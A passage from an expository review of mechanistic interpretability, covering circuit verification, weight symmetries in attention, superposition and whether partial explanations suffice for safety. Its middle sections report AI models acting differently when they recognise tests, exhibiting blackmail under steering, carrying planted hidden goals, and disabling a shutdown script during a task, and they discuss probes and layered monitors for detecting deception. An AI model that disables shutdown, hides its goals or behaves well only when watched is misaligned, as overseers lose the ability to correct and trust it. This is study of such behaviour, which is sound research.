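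This method guarantees that every circuit it finds meets the standard. Circuits tested only on sample images met it in 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they averaged 19.2 filters (the pattern detectors of an image network), compared with 16.5 for the circuits tested only on samples. But finding a proven circuit took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

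Hadad and colleagues also show why removing one component at a time can miss a smaller circuit. Suppose one part of a network outputs $x_2$, two others both output $x_1$, and the network combines all three with XOR. Two equal values cancel out under XOR, so the result is $x_2$. Removing any one part changes the result, so the search stops at three parts, even though the first would be enough by itself. To detect such cases, they compute a lower bound on the size of any circuit that meets their standard. In some runs, the circuit they had found was exactly that size, so no smaller circuit meets the standard.

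These experiments support the worst-case reply, at least for small networks, but they do not yet settle it for language models. Hadad and colleagues say that current verification software is still limited on state-of-the-art models. Their guarantees also cover only regions around chosen images, not every possible input.

### Gauge freedom, superposition and non-stationarity

The sceptics' argument from gauge freedom can succeed even if someone finds a short and accurate description of a network. If an explanation depends on a choice of weights or coordinates that doesn't affect the network's outputs, it is partly arbitrary. The argument works only if the alternatives differ in a way that matters to the explanation and aren't just two labels for the same thing.

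The argument from superposition is that no list of features is uniquely correct, and that interference between features leaves errors that a simple list doesn't account for. Optimists can reply that only a few features are active at a time, which may rule out most of the alternative lists.

Non-stationarity could make an explanation outdated by the time researchers finish it, because the model's representations or weights may have changed. How serious this is depends on whether the changes affect the mechanisms the explanation describes and on how quickly researchers can recheck it.

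## The view that partial explanations are enough

The sceptics' objections matter less if nobody needs a complete explanation. Some researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict a model's behaviour, change it, or detect a problem. For example, someone who only wants to know when the largest-number networks are likely to fail can ignore the small residues the explanation leaves out.

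The best argument for this standard is that people can check whether an explanation meets it. An experimenter can count how often a prediction comes true or an intervention works. It is much harder to say how much safer a model becomes when an autoencoder's reconstruction error falls by half. A practical test also lets researchers compare interpretability with easier methods, such as rewording the prompt, and learn whether looking inside the network was worth the effort.

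### What Google DeepMind's team gave up

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim to completely reverse engineer neural networks. In a late 2025 statement, Nanda and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, they are giving up on that goal. They now choose problems they think matter for making advanced AI safe, and they want the work to be useful within about ten years. They still regard reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time.

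One reason for the change is disappointment with the results so far. Sparse autoencoders leave large errors, and bigger ones pick up concepts that smaller ones missed, which suggests the errors are not just interference. Networks also compensate when an experimenter disables a component, so the results of such experiments are hard to interpret. Models increasingly solve problems by writing long chains of reasoning, calling tools and holding conversations, which makes the full algorithm far more complex than a single pass through the network. Models designed to be interpretable might avoid some of these problems, but the team sees no sign that they will become cheap enough to replace leading models.

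Nanda and colleagues picture a network as an orderly structure that drives the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They think the field's successes come from the orderly part. Sceptics start from a similar premise, that short descriptions leave out the handling of rare cases, but draw a different conclusion. If the computation behind dangerous behaviour is in the orderly part, a partial explanation may be enough to find it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) guesses that deception is in the orderly part, but says he can't be sure.

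### Proxy tasks

The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks. Researchers start from a goal for future systems, such as detecting hidden aims, and choose a test on present models only if success would make them more confident of reaching that goal. A lie detector that recognises only explicit statements like "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss strategic deception. Researchers try the simplest methods first and use more complicated ones only when the simple ones fail.

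A proxy task can also test understanding. In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model, which is trained to work through problems at length, with a base model that lacks this training. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but did not do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the text while the reasoning model occasionally signalled it to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This supports the guess but does not explain how either model solves the individual steps.

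One commenter on the statement objects that planning for usefulness steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone restricted themselves to plans that would work within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to support. But they expect it to attract too many people anyway, because researchers enjoy it. This is a guess, and they find it hard to tell whether too many people are working on reverse engineering.

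### Useful explanations and true ones

Some philosophers think a useful explanation isn't defective just because other explanations are also correct. On pragmatic accounts of explanation, such as those of Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, a good explanation serves the purposes of the people who ask for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes how, on this view, having several explanations of a network may not matter if each one lets people predict and control it.

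A related position, explanatory pluralism, holds that understanding a complex system often requires several models suited to different aims. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and no one level contains all the real mechanisms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that networks may likewise have no single true division into parts. They think that when a larger autoencoder splits one feature into several narrower ones, both lists of features may be legitimate, though researchers often take the split as a sign that they haven't yet found the right list. They think researchers should judge the lists by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

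Physics has a well-known case of rival descriptions with the same predictions. Take a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, at distance $x$ from its resting point, with a dot for the rate of change over time. The Lagrangian formulation describes the system by its position and velocity:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot{x}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \;\Rightarrow\; m\ddot{x} = -kx$$

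The Hamiltonian formulation describes it by its position and momentum $p$:

$$H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad \dot{x} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p} = \frac{p}{m}, \quad \dot{p} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x} = -kx \;\Rightarrow\; m\ddot{x} = -kx$$

Both formulations give the same equation of motion, so no measurement of the spring can favour one over the other, and physicists use both without difficulty. Méloux and colleagues cite them as an example of theories that posit different underlying entities but agree on every experiment.

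The comparison is only partly reassuring for interpretability. A physicist can use the rule $p = \partial L/\partial \dot{x}$ to translate one formulation into the other, but two accounts of a network may have no such translation. Méloux and colleagues looked for conflicts by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the way of simplifying it. In very small networks, they found many incompatible explanations of which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it. Pluralism doesn't justify these conflicts, because the explanations serve the same purpose at the same level of detail. A pragmatist can still accept all of them as long as their predictions match in the cases that matter. But the predictions may differ for an untried input or intervention, and then anyone relying on the wrong explanation will make a wrong prediction.

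### What partial methods have found

Nanda and colleagues' leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, because Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and took the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team tried to suppress this recognition with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour.

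The simplest way to make a steering vector is to run the model on two prompts that differ in the relevant concept. Here, $x_{+}$ might suggest a test and $x_{-}$ real use. If $a(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, the vector $v$ and the altered activation $a'$ are

$$v = a(x_{+}) - a(x_{-}), \qquad a' = a - \alpha v,$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With such a vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in roughly 8 per cent of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Lindsey's team needed neither a list of the model's features nor an account of how it recognises tests.

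This is good evidence that the 0 per cent score was misleading, but the 8 per cent figure is harder to interpret. The vector may also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause the behaviour it was meant to reveal. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it is important to check. They also note that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to blackmail people, one of the behaviours that steering had brought out. So the measured rate depends on the choice of vector, and choosing well requires some understanding of what each vector does.

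Researchers can also plant the right answer themselves, as in the exercise that Amodei cites. In one such test, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams tried to discover it. Nanda and colleagues think the work taught researchers something about finding hidden goals and count it among the successes of sparse autoencoders. But the teams also had a dataset containing a small fraction of obviously suspicious training texts. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work for a goal that arose without such texts.

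Sparse autoencoders have been more useful for suggesting ideas that nobody had thought to test. Researchers studying why models invent facts came across features that seemed to track whether the model had any information about a named person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent answers where it would otherwise have answered "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to simple questions. One correct entry in the feature dictionary was enough for this, so the dictionary did not have to be complete.

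### When a simpler method does as well

DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance needed no interpretability tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a series of mathematics problems on a computer when it received a warning that the computer would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions and sometimes gave priority to the mathematics, which can look like self-preservation. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied.

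That explanation may not hold for other models. Palisade, a research organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The method also relies on the model writing out its reasoning honestly.

Other comparisons also favour simple methods. Contrary to its expectations, DeepMind's team found that classifiers built on a few sparse autoencoder features mostly coped no better with unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property directly from the activations. An apparent exception is the detection of personal information, where another group found that autoencoders did better overall, although they did worse on English text alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompting often controls behaviour better than methods that alter a model's internals.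 DeepMind's team concluded that autoencoders are good for discovering the unexpected, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for usually do better to build a dataset for it. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

### Showing that something is absent

A single correct feature can show that a model represents something. The main objection to relying on partial explanations for safety is that finding more features, however many, can't show that the model represents nothing else. A developer who wants assurance that a model has no hidden goal needs a method that would have found such a goal wherever it was, and success on known cases doesn't show that a method can do this.

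Nanda largely accepts the objection. He used to share Amodei's view that looking inside a model is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks people who argue for this hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, whose tools also miss things. A capable model might even learn to compute in ways that researchers can't interpret with those tools. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks finding nothing is only weak evidence that it is aligned.

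A calculation makes the asymmetry clearer. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive, and a detector gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of honest models. If it catches a share $s$ of deceptive models, the chance that a model is deceptive despite a clean result is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-s)}{0.1\,(1-s) + 0.9 \times 0.95}.$$

If $s = 0.8$, the probability of a hidden goal after a clean result is 2.3 per cent. If $s = 0.2$, it is 8.6 per cent, only slightly below the starting probability. An alarm raises the probability substantially in both cases, to 64 and 31 per cent respectively. A clean result is therefore reassuring only if $s$ is high, and tests with planted goals can estimate $s$ only for goals like the planted ones.

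Barez and colleagues therefore recommend ambitious interpretability to anyone whose main aim is to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour in the long term. But they accept that current tools fall far short of complete understanding, so these tools cannot yet provide such a guarantee.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggests that understanding 99.9 per cent of a model would be enough, because researchers could run only that part and leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Nanda replies that the part they kept might not be as clean as it looked. Features may not quite match their labels, their exact strengths can carry extra information, and many rules that make sense individually could combine in unexpected ways. He is more doubtful that anyone can reach 99.9 per cent, since current explanations cover much less.

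Nanda's own answer is to combine several imperfect safeguards. Probes need so little compute that they can run all the time, and when one detects something suspicious, it can trigger a slower check, such as having another model read the written reasoning. He suggests that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. If each safeguard missed 20 per cent of cases and the misses were independent, five safeguards would together miss only about 0.03 per cent. In practice, the misses may not be independent, because a model that recognises tests may pass several of them for that same reason. Interpretability can therefore be worth adding even if it is no more accurate than the other safeguards, provided it fails in different cases.

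Nanda thinks such a combination could help a lot with early systems that are dangerous but still easier to evaluate and control. He doesn't think it would be reliable against an AI far more capable than people. He sees three options for such an AI: not building it, hoping that AI researchers find better methods first, or deploying it without fully reliable safeguards.

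## Whether weight symmetries leave the explanation undetermined

Gauge freedom undermines an explanation only if changing the weights can change the explanation's claims without changing the model's outputs. Feature dictionaries with more entries than dimensions are ambiguous for a separate reason, since they can differ even when the weights stay fixed. The "gauge theory of superposition" uses "gauge" in another sense, for frames attached to contexts.

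### The freedom inside an attention head

Write the activation at one position as a row of numbers $x$, and the activation at another position as $y$. An attention head computes a query $q = xW_Q$ and a key $k = yW_K$. Their dot product is a score, and the head attends more to positions with higher scores:

$$\text{score} = q k^\top = x\,W_Q W_K^\top\,y^\top.$$

Now take any invertible matrix $A$, and replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q A$ and $W_K$ with $W_K (A^{-1})^\top$. The new score is

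$$x\,W_Q A A^{-1} W_K^\top\,y^\top = x\,W_Q W_K^\top\,y^\top,$$

which is the same as before. For example, let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both be the identity matrix, $x = y = (1, 1)$, and $A = \text{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$. The query changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 0.5)$ and the key from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.5, 2)$. The score was $1 + 1 = 2$ and is still $2 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$.

The value and output matrices have a similar freedom. The head sums the values $yW_V$ from different positions, weighted by attention, and multiplies the result by $W_O$. Since there is no nonlinear step between the two matrices, replacing $W_V$ with $W_V B$ and $W_O$ with $B^{-1} W_O$ leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible $B$. The order of the heads is also arbitrary, because the layer adds their outputs together.

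Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that standard attention has no other symmetries under certain conditions. The full set is

$$G_{\max} = \big(GL(d_k)^h \times GL(d_v)^h\big) \rtimes S_h.$$

Here $h$ is the number of heads, $d_k$ the width of the queries and keys, and $d_v$ the width of the values. $GL(n)$ is the set of invertible $n \times n$ matrices, and each head has its own $A$ and $B$. $S_h$ is the set of ways to reorder the heads, and $\rtimes$ means that reordering them also moves their matrices.

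The theorem requires the weight matrices to have full column rank, so that no dimension of a head is redundant. It also requires "head-wise attention controllability", a condition on how freely inputs can vary each head's attention. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar theorem that requires every head to have a different product $W_Q W_K^\top$. If two heads had the same product, they would always attend to the same positions, and one could take over part of the other's output without changing the total. Almost all possible weight settings meet the conditions of this second theorem. Wang and Wang tested their result on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. Changes that their theorem allows preserved the outputs to machine precision, while other changes caused large errors.

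A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads. If each head is 64 wide, $A$ and $B$ each have $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ free entries, which gives

$$2 \times 64 \times 64 \times 144 = 1{,}179{,}648$$

free dimensions. This is about 1 per cent of the weights in a model with 110 million of them. The share is small, but it is enough to change every query, key and value in the model.

### Rotary position encoding

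Many recent models, including Llama and Qwen, have less freedom because they use rotary position encoding. This method groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Different pairs rotate at different speeds. The score then depends on the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens:

$$\text{score} = x\,W_Q\,R(\tau)\,W_K^\top\,y^\top.$$

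The rotation $R(\tau)$ is now between $A$ and $A^{-1}$, so $A$ and $A^{-1}$ cancel at every distance only if $A$ commutes with all the rotations. The matrix in the example does not, so at a distance where $R(\tau)$ is a quarter turn, the change moves the score of the query and key from 0 to $-3.75$ or $3.75$, depending on the direction of the turn.

Wang and Wang show that the allowed matrices typically rotate each pair and scale both of its entries by the same factor. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or 64 per head instead of 4,096. The values don't pass through the rotary step, so $B$ remains unrestricted. The model with 144 heads would still have $144 \times (64 + 4{,}096) = 599{,}040$ free dimensions.

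In another common design, several query heads share one key matrix, which reduces the freedom further. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that those heads must also share one rotation of their queries and keys.

### One rotation for the whole model

The rotation of the residual stream that Elhage and colleagues describe is a separate freedom. If a rotation matrix $R$ turns every $x$ into $xR$, then $W_Q$ must become $R^\top W_Q$ and $W_O$ must become $W_O R$ to compensate. *ARO* (2026) explains that the embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix must use the same $R$, because otherwise a layer would add its output to a stream that used different coordinates. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that giving each layer its own rotation would require adding a rotation to every residual connection.

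Wang and Wang obtain the symmetries of a complete model by combining those of its layers. This leaves out rotations of the residual stream, because their theorem concerns changes that preserve each attention layer's function. Rotating the stream changes every layer's function, since each layer then receives rotated inputs and produces rotated outputs, but the function of the whole model stays the same. For a stream of 768 dimensions, these rotations have $768 \times 767 / 2 = 294{,}528$ free dimensions.

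Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries across the layers of a deep model. They also tested how far the known symmetries account for differences between trained networks. In small image and text classifiers, they reset the first attention layer, retrained it from different random starting points and averaged the weights of the copies. Averaging usually damages performance, because the copies use different internal coordinates. Aligning only the order of the heads left 41 to 96 per cent of the damage, while also aligning the coordinates within them left about 7 to 12 per cent. Much of the apparent difference between the copies was therefore gauge freedom.

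The alignment failed when Tran and colleagues reset and retrained whole models on large datasets such as ImageNet and WikiText-103. The retrained models may really differ, but Tran and colleagues could not check whether they had found the best alignment.

### What singles out particular axes

The MLP layers have much less freedom, because they apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have inputs $(1, -1)$. The ReLU turns these into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ rather than $(1, 0)$. So we can't rotate the neurons freely.

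We can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the network's output. If the activation function is ReLU, we can also multiply a neuron's input weights by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number, since $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for $c > 0$. The order and scale of the neurons are therefore arbitrary, but the division of the layer into neurons isn't. Researchers say these layers have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out certain axes, but those axes may still be hard to interpret.

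Normalisation also singles out axes, but only in how people write down the weights. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides each activation by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotation doesn't affect the division, but unequal gains prevent us from mixing coordinates. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that if no two coordinates have equal gains in every normalisation layer, we can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. Sweeney found that five public models meet this condition. LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the average of the entries, allows only reordering and flipping all the signs together.

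However, anyone can multiply the gains into the next weight matrix and set them to 1. This restores the full freedom to rotate without changing the outputs. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses such rotations to compress models by deleting rows and columns from their matrices.

The optimiser, which updates the weights during training, may also favour certain axes. Adam, a widely used optimiser, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, study how this affects LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. As with queries and keys, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the product unchanged. But Li and colleagues prove that, with shared settings, Adam preserves this equivalence during training only if the inserted matrix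 just reorders components or flips their signs. With any other matrix, two versions of a model that start out computing the same function can come to compute different ones as training continues.

The product of the query and key matrices has the same form, so Adam probably treats attention similarly, but the proof covers only LoRA. The proof also doesn't show that the axes Adam favours have any meaning. It comes from a technical report that its authors wrote with an AI model and did not submit to a journal or conference.

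### Which claims depend on the choice

Most claims about features in the residual stream survive these changes. The matrices $A$ and $B$ don't affect the stream at all. Rotating the stream turns a feature $f$ into $fR$, but it turns every other feature in the same way, so dot products stay the same:

$$(fR)(gR)^\top = f R R^\top g^\top = f g^\top.$$

Features that were perpendicular before a rotation are still perpendicular after it. If removing one of them stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, removing the rotated version has the same effect. A sparse autoencoder with a rotated dictionary has the same codes and the same loss. Descriptions that differ only by a rotation can therefore be translated into each other by an exact rule, like the two formulations of the mass on a spring.

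Claims that refer to particular coordinates of the stream are less secure. Sweeney points out that coordinate 17 in one model can be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function. When he reordered the coordinates, flipped signs and changed the steering vectors to match, the vectors kept their effects to within 0.0001. But the lists of the ten most important coordinates before and after had no entries in common, so such a list depends on how the coordinates happen to be labelled and is not a finding about the model.

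Sweeney's experiments also show that overlooking part of the symmetry can make a transfer fail. He moved a LoRA adapter, a small set of fine-tuned weights, to a relabelled copy of a Qwen model. When he reordered the adapter's coordinates and flipped their signs to match, accuracy on a sentiment task was 94.4 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent before the move. Without the sign flips, accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent, about the same as with no adapter.

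The argument from gauge freedom is strongest against measurements of queries and keys. The keys $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. With the same $A$ as before, they become $(0.5, 2)$ and $(0.5, -2)$, whose cosine is about $-0.88$. With $A = \text{diag}(\tfrac12, 2)$, the cosine is $+0.88$. The attention scores are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from them whether the keys are unrelated, nearly opposite or nearly the same.

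Rotary encoding doesn't fully solve this problem, because each pair of entries can still have its own scale. The keys $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ are perpendicular. If we double the first pair in every key and halve it in every query, their cosine similarity becomes 0.6.

Sparsity also depends on the choice of $A$. Rotating the key $(1, 1)$ by 45 degrees gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which has one non-zero entry instead of two. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the reconstruction loss of a sparse autoencoder trained on keys is unchanged only under rotations and reflections. Stretching one direction makes errors in that direction count for more, so training may produce a different dictionary even though the model behaves identically.

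Yao and colleagues apply their argument to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys. KeyDiff uses the cosines between keys to choose which to discard, and its developers also used cosines and lengths to explain why it works. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works. But its choices can differ between two versions of a model that compute the same function, so the geometry that supposedly explains its success isn't a property of that function.

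Comparing probes with steering vectors can cause a similar mistake. Researchers take the dot product of a probe with an activation, but they add a steering vector to the activation. Because both vectors have the same number of entries, researchers often compare them or use one in place of the other. But if a change of weights multiplies the keys by a matrix $M$, we must multiply a steering vector for the keys by $M$ and a probe by the inverse transpose of $M$. Suppose both start as $(1, 1)$ and $M = \text{diag}(\tfrac12, 2)$. The steering vector becomes $(0.5, 2)$ and the probe becomes $(2, 0.5)$, so they no longer point in the same direction. A rotation matrix equals its own inverse transpose, so rotating the residual stream changes both vectors in the same way.

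| Quantity | When $A$ or $B$ changes | When the residual stream rotates |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores and model outputs | Same | Same |
| Cosine between two residual-stream features | Same | Same |
| Effect of removing a residual-stream feature | Same | Same, if the feature rotates too |
| Coordinates with the largest values in the residual stream | Same | Can change |
| Cosine between two keys | Can change | Same |
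| Number of non-zero entries in a key | Can change | Same |
| Singular values of $W_Q W_K^\top$ | Same | Same |

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a developer has one particular set of weights, and that the cosines between its keys are facts about that set. They argue only that a cosine that depends on $A$ describes those weights and the training run that produced them. Anyone making a more general claim should check that the same geometry appears in several runs, which it may well do if Adam favours certain axes.

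### Using only what stays the same

One response is to describe the model using only quantities that the weight symmetries leave unchanged. For queries and keys, the natural choice is the product $W_Q W_K^\top$, because without rotary encoding the query and key weights affect the attention scores only through this product. With rotary encoding, there is one product $W_Q R(\tau) W_K^\top$ for each distance $\tau$. For values and output, the corresponding product is $W_V W_O$. The explanation of the largest-number networks already takes this approach. It describes how strongly the head attends to each number and what the head copies, so changing $A$ or $B$ would not affect the explanation.

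Measurements that depend on $A$ often have a replacement that doesn't. To judge whether one key could stand in for another, Yao and colleagues suggest measuring how much the swap would change the scores:

$$d(k_1, k_2)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(q \cdot (k_1 - k_2))^2\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the queries that the head produces. If the only query is $(1, 1)$, the keys $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at distance 2. After the change by $A = \text{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$, the query is $(2, 0.5)$, the keys differ by $(0, 4)$, and the distance is still 2. This measure is also closer to what KeyDiff needs, because a key affects attention only through its dot products with queries.

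In a model with a 768-dimensional stream and a head 64 wide, the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ has 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that anyone training such products directly must enforce this rank limit or accept a different class of models. This makes the products awkward for training, but researchers explaining an existing model only need to read them.

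Using invariant quantities removes the arbitrary part of a description but doesn't divide the rest into meaningful parts. The product of a head's query and key matrices gives the attention score for any two activations, but researchers still need to identify features in the residual stream to learn that the head attends to the subject of a sentence.

### Choosing a basis

The other response is to agree on one convenient basis. For a single attention head without rotary encoding, the singular value decomposition $W_Q W_K^\top = U S V^\top$ splits the product into separate directions and ranks them by strength. Setting $W_Q = U S^{1/2}$ and $W_K = V S^{1/2}$ leaves the attention scores unchanged. If the non-zero singular values are all different, the only remaining choice is the sign of each direction. Two researchers who start from equivalent weights will therefore get the same keys, up to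 those signs.

This makes their results reproducible, but the choice is still a convention. Another researcher could choose a basis where the keys vary equally in all directions, and would generally find different cosines. The best basis also depends on its purpose. *GaugeQuant* (2026), for example, looks for rotations that make a model easier to store at lower numerical precision, but these rotations may not make it easier to understand.

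In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) build a preferred direction into the model instead. During training, they add an unlearned bias $b_Q$ to the queries in each head, which multiplies the attention that a key $k$ receives by $e^{k \cdot b_Q}$ before normalization. The head can therefore learn to boost or suppress a whole class of tokens by aligning their keys with or against the bias. In small GPT-2 models, they found heads that used the bias to boost meaningful classes of tokens. Researchers can thus see what the chosen direction does, but the method requires training a new model and fixes only one axis in each head.

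In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the Local Interaction Basis, an earlier attempt to find a basis that reveals the structure of existing networks. It drops directions that don't affect later layers and aligns the rest so that features in neighbouring layers have as few connections as possible. On a network trained to do modular addition and on an image classifier, it found more features that mattered to the computation, with sparser connections between them, than principal component analysis, which picks the directions where activations vary most. It brought no substantial improvement on language models.

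That failure suggests choosing the wrong axes isn't the main obstacle in language models. Superposition may be part of the reason. A 768-dimensional stream has 768 axes in any basis, so if the model represents more features than that, no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

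## Whether a network with more features than dimensions has one list of features

Because of superposition, researchers have to recover far more feature directions than the activations have dimensions, and these directions overlap. Several different lists of directions may fit the activations equally well, even when the network's weights are fixed.

### How sparse features share dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies the sharing of dimensions in very small networks. Each network receives a list of feature strengths $x$, compresses it into fewer numbers $h$, and tries to recover the original list:

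$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction. When its features are often active, a network with five features and two dimensions gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When the features are rarely active, it stores all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31 and all other pairs have −0.81. Suppose each bias is −0.31 and only the first feature is active, with strength 1. The first output is then 0.69 and the other four are zero, so the network recovers the right feature, though too weakly. Suppose instead that the first and third features are both active, each with strength 1. Each one lowers the other's reading to 0.19, and the bias pushes both below zero, so both outputs are zero. The second feature is inactive,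 but it lies between them and receives 0.31 from each. Its output after the bias is 0.31, and the other four outputs are zero.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlaps as the harmful kind because they create false readings. In the pentagon, negative overlaps can also be harmful because they hide features that are active together.

Such errors are rare if the features are sparse. If each of the five is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on about one input in a thousand. If each is active half the time, two or more are active on 81 per cent of inputs. Training can therefore reduce the total error by storing extra features, even though this causes occasional mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that common or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare or unimportant ones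 together adds less error. This could make a rare but dangerous behaviour harder to find, since its features may be among those that overlap most.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also shows that small networks can compute simple functions, such as absolute values, on features in superposition. It suggests that real networks may be noisy approximations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own dimension. If so, there is a true list of features, the larger network's. But researchers have only the smaller network, and its activations may not be enough to determine that list.

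### The smallest possible overlap

No arrangement of directions avoids interference altogether once there are more features than dimensions. Let $w_1, \dots, w_K$ be $K$ directions of length 1 in $N$ dimensions. The Welch bound, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) applies to this problem, limits how small their average squared overlap can be:

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{K-N}{N(K-1)}.$$

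To prove the bound, let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions, so that $W^\top W$ contains all their dot products. The eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ add up to $K$, because each direction has length 1, and at most $N$ of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared dot products, and its minimum is $K^2/N$, reached when $N$ eigenvalues equal $K/N$. Subtracting $K$ for each direction's dot product with itself, and dividing by the $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs of different directions, gives the bound.

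For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a common size for a dictionary on a small language model, the bound is

$$\frac{16{,}384 - 768}{768 \times 16{,}383} \approx 0.00124,$$

which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.035. This is tiny for a single pair. But suppose 64 features are active at once, each with strength 1, and that the signs of their overlaps are effectively random. The reading of any one of them then has an error of about $\sqrt{63 \times 0.00124} \approx 0.28$. The inactive features get false readings of the same size. If these follow a bell curve, about 620 of the 16,320 inactive features will read above 0.5, and about three will read above 1, which is the correct reading for an active feature.

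Real networks can do better than this estimate. The bound is an average over all pairs, so features that often occur together could overlap less than the rest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the bound doesn't directly limit the error of a nonlinear decoder, and an SAE's biases or TopK rule remove many false readings. But any rule that removes weak false readings will also remove some weakly active features.

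### Real weights and interference weights

Overlap also affects the connections between features. If one layer writes features to the residual stream and a later layer reads them, the effective weight between any two features depends on how much their directions overlap. Some connections exist only because the features share dimensions, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

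In the pentagon network, the effective weights are the 25 entries of $W^\top W$. A network with five dimensions could connect each feature only to itself, with a weight of 1. So the five diagonal entries are real weights, and the other 20, each 0.31 or −0.81, are interference. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how interference stays small when few features share the space and becomes substantial as more do.

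Olah and colleagues compare two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights a network would use if it had room for every feature. Under the second, which requires no ideal network, an effective weight counts as real if deleting it alone makes the loss noticeably worse. In two separately trained copies of a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

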